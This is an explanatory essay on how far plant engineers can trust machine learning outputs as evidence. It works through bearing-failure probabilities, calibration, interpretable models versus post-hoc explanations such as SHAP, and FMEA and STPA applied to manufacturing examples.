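# Inscrutable and inconclusive evidence from machine learning models in industrial decisions

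## What makes a model's output good or bad evidence

Factories use machine learning models to forecast breakdowns, inspect parts and compare suppliers. These models are programs that work out their rules from past examples instead of getting them from a programmer. In a large model, the rules consist of millions of numerical weights, which nobody can read the way an engineer reads a wiring diagram. People still act on the outputs, but how far they should depends on what kind of evidence an output is. Philosophers of technology have terms for this that apply fairly well in industrial plants.

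Suppose a plant engineer is on a night shift when a model monitoring a packaging line gives a 6% chance that the main drive bearing will fail before morning. The bearing sounds normal. Stopping the line will certainly cost money, but letting it run risks a much larger bill. The engineer does not know whether 6% is right for this bearing, cannot see how the model got that number from the sensor readings, and has doubts about one of the sensors.

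### Inconclusive, inscrutable and misguided evidence

*The ethics of algorithms: Mapping the debate* (Mittelstadt et al., 2016) names each of those worries. Evidence is inconclusive when the output leaves the conclusion uncertain because it is a probability or a correlation, not an established fact or cause. It is inscrutable when nobody can inspect or follow the connection between the output and the data behind it. It is misguided when faulty or unrepresentative data have made the output unreliable. The Council of Europe's *Common ethical challenges in AI* restates these definitions and adds that even sound statistical knowledge may hold only for a population, while the action falls on an individual. That concern is about people, but it also applies to bearings, since a failure rate that holds across four hundred bearings of one type does not establish whether the one on this line will fail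 tonight.

An output can have any of these faults without the others. Suppose a maintenance team has a rule, based on ten years of good records, that six in a hundred bearings hotter than 90 °C fail within the shift. The rule is easy to follow and the data are sound, but the evidence is inconclusive because the other 94 keep running. Now suppose a neural network (a model built from layers of weighted sums) reads the serial numbers stamped on housings, and a million of its readings, checked against the register, contain no errors. This is about as conclusive as factory evidence gets, but it is inscrutable because nobody can say how the network reads the numbers. Misguided evidence can be easy to follow and also seem conclusive. A two-line rule may separate good batches from bad ones perfectly in the records, but it is worthless if the thermometer used for those records read ten degrees low.

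*The Ethics of Algorithms: Key Problems and Solutions* (Tsamados, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2021) updates the 2016 classification. Unlike the earlier version, it counts some cases of poor data as inconclusive evidence, because a pattern may belong to the dataset and not to the system that produced it. For a plant, it is more useful to treat every data fault as misguided evidence, because data faults and inconclusive evidence need different repairs. A new thermometer fixes a data fault but does not reduce the uncertainty in an accurate estimate of 6%.

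Tsamados and colleagues also reject the idea that enough data will eliminate inconclusive evidence, since more data can produce more spurious connections. For example, two hundred sensors in a plant form 19,900 pairs. If an unrelated pair has a one-in-a-thousand chance of looking strongly correlated, about twenty pairs will look that way by chance. They also warn of automation bias, the tendency of people to set aside their own experienced judgment because a computer's result seems objective. An engineer who hears that a bearing sounds healthy has evidence too, but may disregard it because of the number on the screen. *Trustworthy, responsible and ethical artificial intelligence in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2025) discusses similar concerns in industry, with 22 illustrative cases.

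### What a 6% warning is worth

Suppose that stopping the line for an inspection costs 20,000, a bearing failure costs 500,000, and the inspection always prevents the failure. If *p* is the probability of failure, the expected loss from running the line is *p* × 500,000. Stopping is cheaper when that loss is more than 20,000, so when *p* is above 20,000 / 500,000, or 4%.

At the model's 6%, the expected loss from running is 30,000, and stopping saves 10,000 on average, so the engineer should stop. If the true figure is 3%, the expected loss is only 15,000, and stopping wastes 5,000 on average. Most people would take both figures to mean that the bearing will probably be fine, even though they lead to opposite decisions.

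The assumption that inspections are perfect also matters. If an inspection catches only half of impending failures, stopping is worthwhile only when the probability of failure is above 8%, so a correct estimate of 6% becomes a reason to keep running.

So the engineer needs the model's probabilities to be calibrated, meaning that they match observed frequencies. Of all the shifts to which a calibrated model gives a 6% chance of failure, about six in a hundred end in failure. The plant can check this without examining the model's inner workings, by collecting every past 6% warning and counting how many of those shifts ended in failure.

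The check takes more data than people tend to expect. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show three failures or fewer in a hundred independent 6% warnings about one time in seven, so engineers with only a hundred such warnings on file cannot distinguish a 6% failure rate from a 3% rate with much confidence. With a thousand warnings they can, because the expected counts are then 60 and 30, and chance rarely produces a difference that large. If engineers stop the line at every warning, however, they prevent the failures that would have followed, and the record no longer shows whether the warnings were right. Somebody then has to open the bearing, grade the wear and use that grade in place of the missing outcome.

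Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If the bearing fails on 3% of all shifts, a model that gives 3% every night is perfectly calibrated and gives no help in choosing the nights on which to stop. The engineer wants probabilities that are both calibrated and different from one night to the next. (For a forecast of a quantity, such as the remaining life of an engine, the matching notion is a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the true value with a stated frequency.)

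The literature uses "high stakes" loosely, but the same figures help to define it. A decision is high stakes when a single wrong output can do damage that later correct outputs do not make up for. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) contrasts high-stakes decisions, where even one false alarm or missed case could be too many, with the low-stakes tasks on which the field developed, such as handwriting recognition and online advertising. An advertiser loses almost nothing on a wrong guess and makes millions of guesses, so only the average result matters. A company with forty packaging lines can perhaps treat a 500,000 failure the same way, but a company that one failure would bankrupt cannot, and no company can if the bearing may throw metal at an operator.

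Higher stakes also make the probability harder to check. If the cost of failure rises to 5 million, the threshold for stopping drops to 0.4%. The engineer then needs to know whether the risk is 0.3% or 0.6%. Telling those apart takes roughly ten times as many warnings as telling 3% from 6%, and few plants have that many.

### Where opacity comes from

When the record of past warnings is too limited to show whether a model's output is good evidence, the natural next step is to examine how the model reached its number. The obstacles to doing this differ from plant to plant. Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished opacity caused by deliberate corporate or state secrecy, by technical illiteracy, and by the character of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they work.

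A single product can be hard for a plant to understand because of secrecy, lack of skill and complexity, and each calls for a different response. If the vendor keeps the model secret, the purchasing contract can oblige it to disclose the model or admit an auditor. If the maintenance team lacks the skill to read a model that a statistician could read, the plant can train people or hire a statistician. Neither disclosure nor expertise solves the problem of complexity. Even with every weight and the help of the person who wrote the code, the plant still can't trace how the model gets from ten thousand sensor readings to "6%". *When is Explainable AI Useful?* (Robbins, 2025) makes the same point about trained networks, whose layers and weights can be inspected but would not make sense even to the programmers.

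Tsamados and colleagues add more mundane causes, including badly structured code and continual updates. Updates matter in a factory because if a vendor retrains its model remotely, an output of 6% in April may come from a different model than an output of 6% in March, and the calibration record the plant built up over the winter describes the old model.

Secrecy can also hide the fact that a simple model would work as well. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) discusses COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. Rudin reports that a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes is equally accurate. A buyer told that a product is too sophisticated to explain should at least ask how a short list of rules would perform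 on the same data.

Using more factors also creates more chances for data-entry errors. If people type in 130 entries per form and get each one wrong 1% of the time, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. Inscrutable evidence makes misguided evidence harder to catch, because a wrong entry that would be easy to spot among the few inputs to a three-rule model goes unnoticed in a large opaque one.

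### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

There are two broad ways to deal with a model's complexity. One is to avoid it by using an interpretable model, whose workings a competent person can follow. The standard example is a short decision tree, such as one that warns only if vibration is above a set level and the bearing is more than three years old. An engineer can trace any warning back through the branches that led to it. The other way is to keep the complex model and add a post-hoc explanation, an account of the output that a separate method produces after the model is trained. One kind is a heat map, usually called a saliency map, that marks the parts of an image that most influenced its classification.

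Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models and that post-hoc explanations are a poor substitute. Her central point is that these explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model they explain. If a simpler explanation matched the complex model everywhere, the plant could use it instead of the model. An explanation used alongside the model must therefore differ from it somewhere, and the user does not know where. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases.

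An explanation can predict a model's outputs well and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses, because it need not reproduce the model's calculation. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with age and criminal history in the data. Saliency maps can also fail by leaving out too much. In an example from Rudin, the maps of the evidence that a picture contains a Siberian husky and that it contains a transverse flute look essentially the same.

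Her argument about outside information applies best to the night shift. Suppose the engineer knows that a fitter replaced the bearing's seal yesterday. The engineer can check whether a readable tree takes seal changes into account, and adjust the 6% if it does not. If the model is opaque, nobody can tell whether the 6% already includes the new seal, or how far to move it.

Rudin argues that readable models need not be less accurate, and calls the commonly assumed trade-off a myth. Her best evidence comes from a large project she worked on to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. The data included free-text trouble tickets, manhole inspections and accounting records for cables going back to the 1890s. On a fixed dataset, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance. The team made much larger gains by reading a model, noticing problems, correcting the data and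 fitting the model again. The most accurate predictors they found were sparse models, which use few inputs.

This is one researcher's experience, though a long one, and her claim is strongest for data like the grid project's, which came in tables whose columns mean something to an engineer. Maintenance logs are similar, but raw vibration signals and X-ray images are not. For images, Rudin claims only that some forms of interpretability are possible without a loss of accuracy. Robbins, by contrast, argues that people turn to machine learning because it picks up patterns they cannot put into words, and that nobody can therefore judge how accurately a post-hoc explanation describes those patterns.

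Users have reason to place some trust in a model that has given a thousand well-calibrated warnings, even if they should discard a bad explanation of its output. Rudin therefore goes too far when she argues that users who cannot trust the explanations cannot trust the model either.

### How Shapley values divide up an output

The post-hoc explanations engineers see most often are feature attributions, which give each input a share of the output. SHAP, a popular family of these, is based on Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is its average contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added.

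An example with two inputs, bearing temperature (A) and vibration (B), illustrates the method. The model outputs a risk score on an arbitrary scale. The score is 10 with neither input, 14 with A alone, 12 with B alone, and 20 with both.

| Order of adding | Contribution of A | Contribution of B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 14 − 10 = 4 | 20 − 14 = 6 |
| B first, then A | 20 − 12 = 8 | 12 − 10 = 2 |
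| Average | 6 | 4 |

A (temperature) receives 6 points and B (vibration) receives 4, which together account for the rise in the score from 10 to 20. Alone, A adds 4 and B adds 2. The other 4 points appear only when both are present, and the averaging splits them equally. An engineer who sees only "temperature 6, vibration 4" cannot tell that 4 of the 10 points depend on the combination.

Ten inputs can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, so software has to use shortcuts or estimates. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so to leave out vibration, the analyst has to substitute vibration readings from other records. The shares then depend on which records the analyst chooses.

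The shares measure how much each input moved this model's score from its starting point, and they do so correctly even when the model is bad or a sensor is broken. They do not identify causes in the plant. Suppose a blocked grease line is ruining the bearing and heating it up. Temperature gets the largest share because the model has a reading for temperature but none for grease. Pointing a fan at the sensor would lower the score but leave the bearing just as close to failure. Rudin makes the same distinction when she notes that "explanation" in this literature refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

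Attributions are still useful because, as Robbins puts it, an explanation can serve as a "hypothesis generator", which points to something worth testing. A large share for temperature is a good reason to inspect the lubrication. The explanation need not match the model perfectly for this purpose, since the inspection will show whether the lubrication is at fault. Robbins is far more doubtful that explanations can help a user judge whether an output is correct. He cites an experiment by Moreira Cunha and Diniz Junqueira Barbosa (2024) in which SHAP explanations confused participants with advanced mathematical training and did not improve their classifications.

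### How the stakes change what opacity costs

Some opaque outputs need more scrutiny than others. *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan, 2022) bases its account of the difference on inductive risk, an older idea in the philosophy of science. Anyone who accepts a hypothesis may be wrong, so how much evidence is enough depends partly on how much harm an error would do. Sullivan applies this idea to accepting a model as a source of understanding, and argues that higher stakes raise the standard for acceptance in two places.

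The value of a model's output as evidence depends partly on the link between the model and the world. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence for that link "link uncertainty". She compares a network that identifies melanoma from photographs of moles with one that classifies people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. The two use roughly the same method and are about equally opaque, but doctors already have strong independent grounds for linking a mole's appearance to cancer. The supposed link between facial structure and orientation is scientifically controversial, and false theories of that kind have been used to support racism and eugenics. The second model therefore needs much more outside evidence before anyone accepts what it seems to show, and examining its inner workings would not supply that evidence.

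The inner bar concerns what the model itself is doing. To learn something from a model, a researcher has to extract a claim of the form "had this input been different, the output would have been different", and the claim has to be faithful to the model. Higher stakes call for more careful extraction, with a more demanding method if necessary. In the orientation case, saliency maps showed that the network relied heavily on make-up and hairstyle, so it was largely not measuring the facial structure the researchers cared about. Sullivan knows Rudin's objections to saliency maps and accepts that most explanation methods can mislead. She concludes that such weaknesses are tolerable in a model that sorts handwritten digits but may be disqualifying in one with serious social consequences.

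In the plant, evidence for the outer link is often easy to get, because a mechanic can open the bearing. Robbins separates outputs that someone can verify independently, like the one about the bearing, from outputs that nobody can, such as the choice of the "best" candidate for a job. A model that ranks suppliers from best to worst is closer to the hiring case. Even if the chosen supplier performs well, a rejected one might have done better, so outside checks help less and support for the ranking depends more on the reasons behind it.

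Sullivan limits her argument to explanation and understanding, leaving deployment aside, and allows that the need for transparency may even be smaller in some high-stakes uses. Deciding whether to stop the line is a question of deployment. If the model's estimates have long been well calibrated for bearings like this one, the engineer can act on the 6% without knowing how the model works, though a thin record or a new type of bearing would change that. Sullivan's argument applies directly when the plant wants to learn from the model why its bearings fail and use the answer to redesign the lubrication system. A wrong answer would affect every line the company builds, and a good calibration record would not have revealed the error.

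## A life-cycle review of 22 manufacturing examples

Brintrup and colleagues look for bad evidence by following a model through the stages of its life cycle. At each stage, they discuss what can go wrong and give short examples from industry. Each example ends with a risk line that names a fault and the harm it can lead to, such as inscrutable evidence, unfair outcomes or unsafe operation.

The review adapts its stages from a life cycle that Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson published in 2021. Data management covers collecting, labelling and cleaning records. Model creation covers choosing a type of model and training it. Verification is testing the model before use, and deployment is running it and keeping it up to date. Fourteen of the 22 examples belong to data management and two to verification. Only one belongs to deployment, in which a forging machine's forecasts got worse after its raw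 material changed. The other five concern the choice and training of models or the privacy of their data.

### Three faults and who noticed them

One company used goods-receipt records from a warehouse to predict when orders would arrive, so that it could hold the right amount of stock. The system flagged items due on Fridays as three days late. The data analytics team found that the goods were arriving on time, but the warehouse had fewer workers on Fridays and often did not log deliveries until Monday.

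If nobody had noticed the logging delay, the company would have classed suppliers that deliver on Fridays as poor performers. Suppose the warehouse always logs Friday's deliveries on Monday. A supplier that delivers on time every weekday would then appear late a fifth of the time. A supplier that delivers only on Fridays, also on time, would appear late every time, and a buyer who trusted the records would probably drop it first.

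Ordinary testing would not reveal this fault, because the model's predictions match the records. It correctly predicts that a Friday delivery will appear in the system on Monday. An analyst who tests it on held-back records would find good accuracy, and it would also pass a calibration check. To find the error, someone has to compare the records with a source outside the purchasing system, such as the drivers' delivery notes.

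The engine-oil example comes from a train manufacturer that wanted to plan maintenance using the amount of metal in oil samples. Engine parts shed metal as they wear, so the amount should rise over time, but on one train it sometimes fell. A member of the data analytics team followed the train in operation and found that the engine had an oil leak and staff were topping up the oil along the route.

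Suppose an oil sample shows 100 units of metal per litre. The engine then loses a quarter of its oil, and staff top it up with clean oil, which lowers the level to 75. Further wear adds 10, so the next sample shows 85. The reading has fallen even though the engine is more worn, and a model that uses the uncorrected readings would delay the overhaul. Brintrup and colleagues conclude that the leak made the data irrelevant to the prediction. A record of the top-ups might have made the data usable, though, because adding back the 25 units lost with the old oil gives a comparable figure of 110.

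In the energy example, a machine tool producer wanted to forecast its factory's energy consumption from sensor data, production schedules and machine attributes. It had no data science team and could not afford a consultant, so it used AutoML, software that automates steps such as tuning a model. The resulting model was over 95% accurate, and the company used it to budget for energy bills. After a few months, the accounting team noticed that the model was vastly underestimating consumption. The model had overfitted, meaning it had learned quirks of its training data instead of patterns that hold for new data. It had also been trained too little on changing production schedules.

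Brintrup and colleagues do not specify what the 95% measured, although "accuracy" usually refers to classifications, not quantities such as megawatt-hours. A good score means little if the test weeks resemble the training weeks. Suppose all the records come from weeks with a single shift, when the factory never used more than 100 megawatt-hours, and the company then adds a second shift and uses 160. A standard decision tree predicts the average of the training records on the same branch, so it can never predict more than 100. The company would have learned more by leaving the weeks with the most unusual schedules out of training and testing the model on those.

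Expertise might also have helped. Brintrup and colleagues cite Krauß and colleagues (2020), who used AutoML to predict which products would be out of specification. They also ran into overfitting, had to correct it by hand, and concluded that AutoML cannot completely replace data science expertise.

The analysts caught the delivery and oil faults because they knew, or found out, how the warehouse and the train operated. The accountants caught the energy fault because they had the bills, but by then the company had been relying on the forecasts for months. Nobody found any of these three faults by examining how a model worked.

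### Testing the labels

Ten of the 22 risk lines mention inscrutable evidence, six mention misguided evidence and two mention inconclusive evidence. In most of the ten inscrutable examples, a model that people can read would not remove the problem, although it should if "inscrutable" means that nobody can follow the connection between an output and its data.

| Example | Cause in the risk line | Would an interpretable model share the fault? |
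|---|---|---|
| Food companies with incompatible product forms | Missing data, wrong model | Yes |
| Allergen records from suppliers | Missing or incorrect data | Yes |
| Carbon emissions inferred from similar companies | Wrong data, aggregated uncertainty | Yes |
| Supply relationships extracted from online text | Uncertain labels | Yes |
| Friday deliveries | Incorrect data | Yes |
| Engine oil | Incorrect data | Yes |
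| Dimensions of 3D-printed products | Lack of machine learning skills | Not if it is a decision tree |
| Order delays | Unexploited features | Yes |
| Supplier prices | Lack of model interpretability | No |
| Factory energy use | Lack of machine learning skills | Yes |

The allergen system is already readable because it relies on a knowledge graph, a network of recorded facts that a person can check one by one. The graph will still be wrong if a supplier fails to report an allergen. In the 3D-printing example, an analyst trained a neural network without putting its inputs on a common scale, and it did no better than random choice. A decision tree would have avoided this problem because it compares each input with its own threshold, whether or not a person can read the tree. Brintrup and colleagues name a lack of interpretability as the cause only in the supplier-price example.

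The review defines inscrutable evidence broadly enough to include a lack of transparency about the training data. This definition fits a food manufacturer that cannot see how its suppliers compiled their allergen lists. It also fits a consultancy that estimates companies' carbon emissions from other companies' self-reported figures without knowing that those figures are wrong. It is less convincing for the Friday deliveries, where the company owned the records and could ask its own warehouse about them.

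The label matters because it suggests a remedy. A company that thinks its delivery forecasts are inscrutable may buy software to explain them. SHAP would probably attribute much of the predicted delay to the day of the week, and a buyer could easily take that as proof that suppliers who deliver on Fridays are unreliable. The company instead needs to log deliveries on the day they arrive.

The label "inconclusive", by contrast, appears too rarely. One example concerns a classifier for supplier delays, whose developers must weigh precision (the share of predicted delays that happen) against recall (the share of actual delays that the model predicts). Low precision leads to unnecessary stock, while low recall leaves the company unprepared for disruptions, which may cost more. This is the night-shift engineer's problem of acting on an uncertain output, but the risk line lists only "unintended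 consequences". Brintrup and colleagues also write that biased data can produce inconclusive evidence through spurious correlations, yet none of their five examples of bias has that label.

Some of the labels have also changed. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (Brintrup, Baryannis and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the review, already had 22 examples. Its summary table lists the energy example only under misguided evidence, whereas the 2025 risk line adds that such models may be inscrutable. The 2023 label seems better, since reading the model would not have supplied the missing schedules.

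The examples cannot show how common any of these faults are. Brintrup and colleagues drew them from expert knowledge and industry experience because there was little published research, and the review gives no frequencies or financial losses. They chose each example to illustrate a problem, so having fourteen of the 22 about data management is not evidence that data problems cause nearly two thirds of failures. A plant manager can use the review as a checklist, but needs another way to decide what to fix first.

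### Failure mode and effects analysis

For decades, engineers have ranked failures using failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). A team of experts lists the ways a product or process could fail and scores each one. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) sets out the method in seven steps. The table applies these steps to the engine-oil example, with scores from 1 to 10 invented for illustration.

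| Step | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Estimate engine wear from metal in the oil | |
| Failure mode | The estimate falls while wear rises | |
| Effect | The overhaul comes too late and the engine fails in service | Severity: 8 |
| Cause | Staff replace leaked oil with clean oil and nobody records it | Occurrence: 4 |
| Control | An analyst may notice that the readings have fallen | Detection: 7 |
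| Risk priority number | 8 × 4 × 7 | 224 |
| Action | Record every top-up and flag every fall in the readings | |

The detection score has to be high when a failure is hard to detect, because otherwise good controls would raise the risk number. Rismani and colleagues describe this scale the other way round, which would make the multiplication misleading. If the new flag lowers the detection score from 7 to 2, the risk number drops to 64 and the team can turn to something more urgent.

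The occurrence score is the hardest to justify for a new model. Nobody at the train manufacturer knows how often unrecorded top-ups spoil the samples. If the team could defend any score from 2 to 8, the risk number could be anywhere from 112 to 448. Multiplying the scores can also rank failures in an odd order. A catastrophic failure with scores of 10, 2 and 2 gets 40, while a minor one with scores of 2, 5 and 5 gets 50, even though a sensible team would deal with the catastrophic failure first.

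FMEA also depends on someone thinking of the cause. *FBS Model-based Maintenance Record Accumulation for Failure-Cause Inference in Manufacturing Systems* (2025) notes that the method aims for comprehensive coverage rather than long causal chains. The oil fault is one such chain, in which a leak leads to top-ups, the top-ups dilute the metal in the oil, and the diluted samples delay the overhaul. A team working in an office could list "faulty sample" as the cause, give it a low score and never hear about the leak.

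### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) handles chains like this one better. Nancy Leveson based it on the view that accidents result from inadequate control of a whole system, not just from failures of its parts. The analyst diagrams who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, then looks for ways the controllers' actions could cause harm.

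For the train, the analysis could go as follows.

1. Define the losses and hazards. The loss is an engine failure in service, and the hazard is a train running with an engine that is worn beyond its limit.
2. Draw the control structure. A maintenance planner controls the engine's condition by ordering overhauls. Information comes back through the oil samples, the laboratory and the model. The staff who top up the oil also act on the engine, but they send no information to the planner or the model.
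3. Identify unsafe control actions. The planner might order no overhaul when the engine needs one, or order it too late.
4. Identify loss scenarios, the ways in which those actions could come about. Staff add clean oil, the metal reading falls, the model reports little wear and the planner postpones the overhaul.

*RL-STPA* (2026) counts deriving safety requirements as a fifth step. Here one requirement would be that the model receives the volume of every top-up before its next estimate. Another could be that the model gives no estimate when the metal reading falls without a recorded reason.

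The leak is the only fault in the loss scenario. The laboratory measures the samples correctly, the model works as trained, and the staff keep the engine supplied with oil. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026), which applies STPA to a medical robot, explains that many modern safety problems come from unsafe interactions between parts that work correctly. A team that checks only for broken parts would miss these problems.

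Idaho National Laboratory (2024) found a similar gap when it used STPA to study how a generic nuclear plant organises preventive maintenance. Its researchers could see from the diagram alone that communication links were missing between key parts of the organisation at the same level. The study does not show that STPA would have uncovered the oil top-ups, because an analyst can only include people they know about in the diagram. Asking who else touches the engine is a good way to find such people, but Brintrup and colleagues' life cycle does not include that question.

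STPA does not use likelihoods, so the team does not have to guess how often staff top up the oil. However, it does not rank the scenarios it finds. A plant could use STPA to find the scenarios and FMEA to rank them, although the occurrence scores would still be guesses.

### What practitioners made of the two methods

Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 practitioners who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning at six companies between June and August 2022. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, with a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and then about ten minutes discussing it.

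The participants strongly agreed that both methods would bring useful structure to their work. They thought FMEA lacked a systematic way to consider how people interact with a model, and many valued STPA for starting with the people affected and what they could lose. But STPA seemed harder to adopt, because it requires more coordination between teams and because many participants already knew something like FMEA. They wanted concrete evidence of STPA's benefits before exploring it. One product manager said the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at".

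The participants had more trouble with the models themselves. They found it hard to divide a model into functions for FMEA or to draw a control structure for it. One research scientist explained that the functions inside a large model have no clear boundaries. This suggests that neither method makes an inscrutable model easier to understand. An engineer can still treat the model as a single component and put checks around it, as with the flag for falling metal readings. None of the three faults above required anyone to look inside the model.

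These were first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering, most of whom worked for large multinational technology companies. Their doubts about culture may not apply to a car-parts factory whose engineers already use FMEA. Their doubts about scoring probably apply there too, because factory engineers have no better record of how often a new model fails.

### Industrial applications so far

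Published examples of either method applied to a machine learning model in a working factory are hard to find. *Hazard Analysis with STPA Methods* examines the control of molten steel levels in a casting machine at an Algerian plant, but the machine runs on conventional programmed controllers, so the study does not test how well STPA works on a learned model. Most of the work reviewed in *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025) uses machine learning to help engineers carry out an FMEA, rather than applying FMEA to a machine learning model.

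Other authors have adapted the methods to machine learning in general. *Introducing the ML FMEA* (2025) takes the version of FMEA that manufacturers use for production processes and applies it to building a model, and names manufacturing among its intended industries. This suits the energy example because the company's mistake was in how it trained and tested the model. A team applying this FMEA step by step would have had to ask how the test could go wrong, and might have thought of a change in the production schedule.

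*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) proposes an "AI-FMEA" that covers a model's surroundings as well as the model. It includes technical failures such as noisy labels, drift and poor calibration, and also organisational conditions, such as unclear escalation paths and weak control over changes, that affect whether anyone notices and contains those failures. The delivery and oil examples both depended on work that nobody had recorded properly, so an FMEA limited to the model would probably have missed them.

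Cost may limit both methods to larger companies. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive, dependent on experts and used mainly in safety-critical fields such as aviation. A machine tool producer that cannot afford a data science consultant is unlikely to pay for a full analysis of its energy forecasts. But it could compare each month's forecast with the bill in a few minutes, which would have exposed the error much sooner.

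## A supplier-price model whose main factor changed when the data were split

In an example from Brintrup and colleagues, a manufacturer's purchasing department wanted to predict suppliers' quotes before they arrived so that it could spot abnormal prices. It collected records of every product it had ordered, from simple parts to ones that are very hard to make.

The lead procurement officer expected multi-sourcing and legacy status to push prices up. The officer thought that buying a part from several suppliers had weakened the relationship with each of them. When a legacy part is being phased out of production, its supplier may assume that the buyer cannot go elsewhere, and charge more.

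The company trained a gradient boosted model, and the results contradicted the officer. Neither multi-sourcing nor legacy status mattered much, and the main factor was which supplier the company asked. Analysts then split the records by price range and trained a separate model on each range. Part complexity mattered most among expensive parts, while the price of simpler parts depended on the supplier's discretion. Brintrup and colleagues write that the company could focus its purchasing strategy better as it learned what drove prices, but they give no prices or scores.

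### How a boosted model scores its inputs

The same change appears with just four invented orders. Supplier A charges 90 and 110 for two simple parts. Supplier B charges 900 for one part and 1,100 for a more complex one.

Gradient boosting makes a prediction by adding up many small decision trees. It starts with the average price, here 550. The first tree splits the orders on the factor that removes the most squared error, here the supplier. A's parts average 450 below the starting price and B's average 450 above it. Software usually applies only a fraction of each correction, to limit the influence of any single tree. If it applies half, the predictions move to 325 for A's parts and 775 for B's. The second tree works on the remaining errors and moves the predictions to 212.5 and 887.5. If each tree can split only once, the third removes more error by splitting on whether the part is the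 complex one than by splitting on supplier again.

*Optimising instrument concepts with Machine Learning* (2026), a cosmology paper that uses the same method, notes that building trees in sequence helps a model adapt to complicated patterns. Building them this way also makes the model more prone to overfitting than a random forest, which trains its trees independently.

A common importance score comes from the same calculation. For each factor, the software adds up how much the questions about it reduce the squared error, then divides by the total. The four prices have a total squared error of 830,200 around their average. Separating the suppliers removes 810,000 of it, or about 98%. Separating B's two parts by complexity removes another 20,000, a little over 2%. A buyer would see supplier listed at 98 and complexity at 2.

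Among B's parts alone, complexity accounts for all of the variance and the supplier for none, because both parts have the same supplier. The pooled and B-only results are both calculated correctly. They differ because the pooled score mostly reflects the gap of 900 between the two suppliers' averages, which is much larger than the gap of 200 between B's parts.

Pooled scores are also a poor test of what the procurement officer believed. Suppose A's part at 110 is a legacy part and otherwise identical to the one at 90. The legacy premium is 22%, which any buyer would care about, but it accounts for only 200 of the 830,200, or about 0.02%, so legacy status would come at the bottom of the list. Training the model on percentage differences would give cheap parts a fairer weight, but the supplier would still account for about 99% of the variance.

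The officer's claim was also about direction, but an importance score has no sign, so a high score for multi-sourcing would not have shown whether it raises or lowers prices. If most legacy parts come from a few suppliers, the trees can also use the supplier's name in place of legacy status, and the supplier's score will then include the legacy premium.

### What the company could do with each answer

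In the invented orders, no part has a quote from both suppliers. Supplier B may charge more than supplier A for the same work, or it may get the harder jobs. The records fit both explanations, which call for different purchasing decisions. To tell them apart, the company has to get quotes from both suppliers for the same part, keeping the other order terms the same.

| If this raises the price | The company could | Evidence that it is a cause |
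|---|---|---|
| The choice of supplier B | Move orders to A or bargain with B | B quotes more than A for the same drawing |
| Part complexity | Simplify the design or loosen tolerances | One supplier quotes less when the difficult feature is removed |
| Supplier discretion | Invite competing bids | Quotes fall when suppliers learn that they have competition |
| Multi-sourcing | Give each part to one supplier | The same supplier quotes less for the whole order than for a share of it, at equal volume |
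| Legacy status | Redesign the product or buy a final stock | Prices rise after a part becomes a legacy part, but not for similar current parts |

Acting on the wrong row could be expensive. If B's parts cost more because they are harder to make, A will probably either quote about 1,000 as well or take the order and fail to make the part.

"Supplier discretion" is an interpretation. Purchasing records probably have no column for it, so the company presumably saw that, among simple parts, the supplier's identity mattered and complexity did not. Differences in delivery distance or order size could produce the same pattern.

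Splitting the records by price was a reasonable way to find out that the main factor changes, but it can create errors because price is what the model is supposed to predict. Suppose two suppliers quote for identical parts, one always at 450 and the other always at 550. A boundary at 500 puts each supplier in its own range, where the choice of supplier explains none of the variation in price, although it causes the entire difference between the quotes. The company also cannot know which range's model to use for a part that has no quote yet.

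Grouping by type of part avoids both problems, since a buyer knows the type in advance. *Machine Learning-Based Manufacturing Cost Prediction from 2D Engineering Drawings via Geometric Features* (Arıkan, Özönder and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with 13,684 drawings of car suspension and steering parts that cost between €0.50 and €50 each. It tunes boosted models separately for 24 product groups, using about 200 features per group, such as line lengths and arc angles. These features give complexity a definite meaning, which it doesn't have in the purchasing example.

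The average error ranged from 3.91% to 18.51% between groups, so whether a quote 15% above the forecast is worth questioning depends on the group. It would stand out where the average error is lowest, but would be unremarkable where it is highest. The purchasing department originally wanted to check quotes in this way. To do so, the company needs good forecasts and a fair idea of their errors, but it doesn't need to know what causes the price.

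### The argument over lost accuracy

A short decision tree trained on the four orders would split them by supplier and then, on B's branch, by complexity. This would have shown the company a structure that the importance list hid. The tree still could not show whether B charges more for the same items or sells more expensive items.

Rudin, who wants readable models like this for high-stakes decisions, also has a technical reason to think they need not be less accurate. A finite dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and if those models are numerous and varied, people can probably read at least one of them. She presents this as a reason to look for such a model, and admits that finding it can take more computing and expert time. In a 2018 credit-scoring contest, the organisers asked for an opaque model with an explanation, but Rudin reports that readable models did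 just as well and one won a prize.

She also proposes two possible rules. The stricter one would forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker one would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report the accuracy of readable alternatives. Most price forecasts are not high stakes, since a bad guess about one bracket costs little, but a decision to drop the only qualified supplier of a critical part could be. The weaker rule makes sense for a purchasing department in both cases, because the department could ask its software vendor for the comparison.

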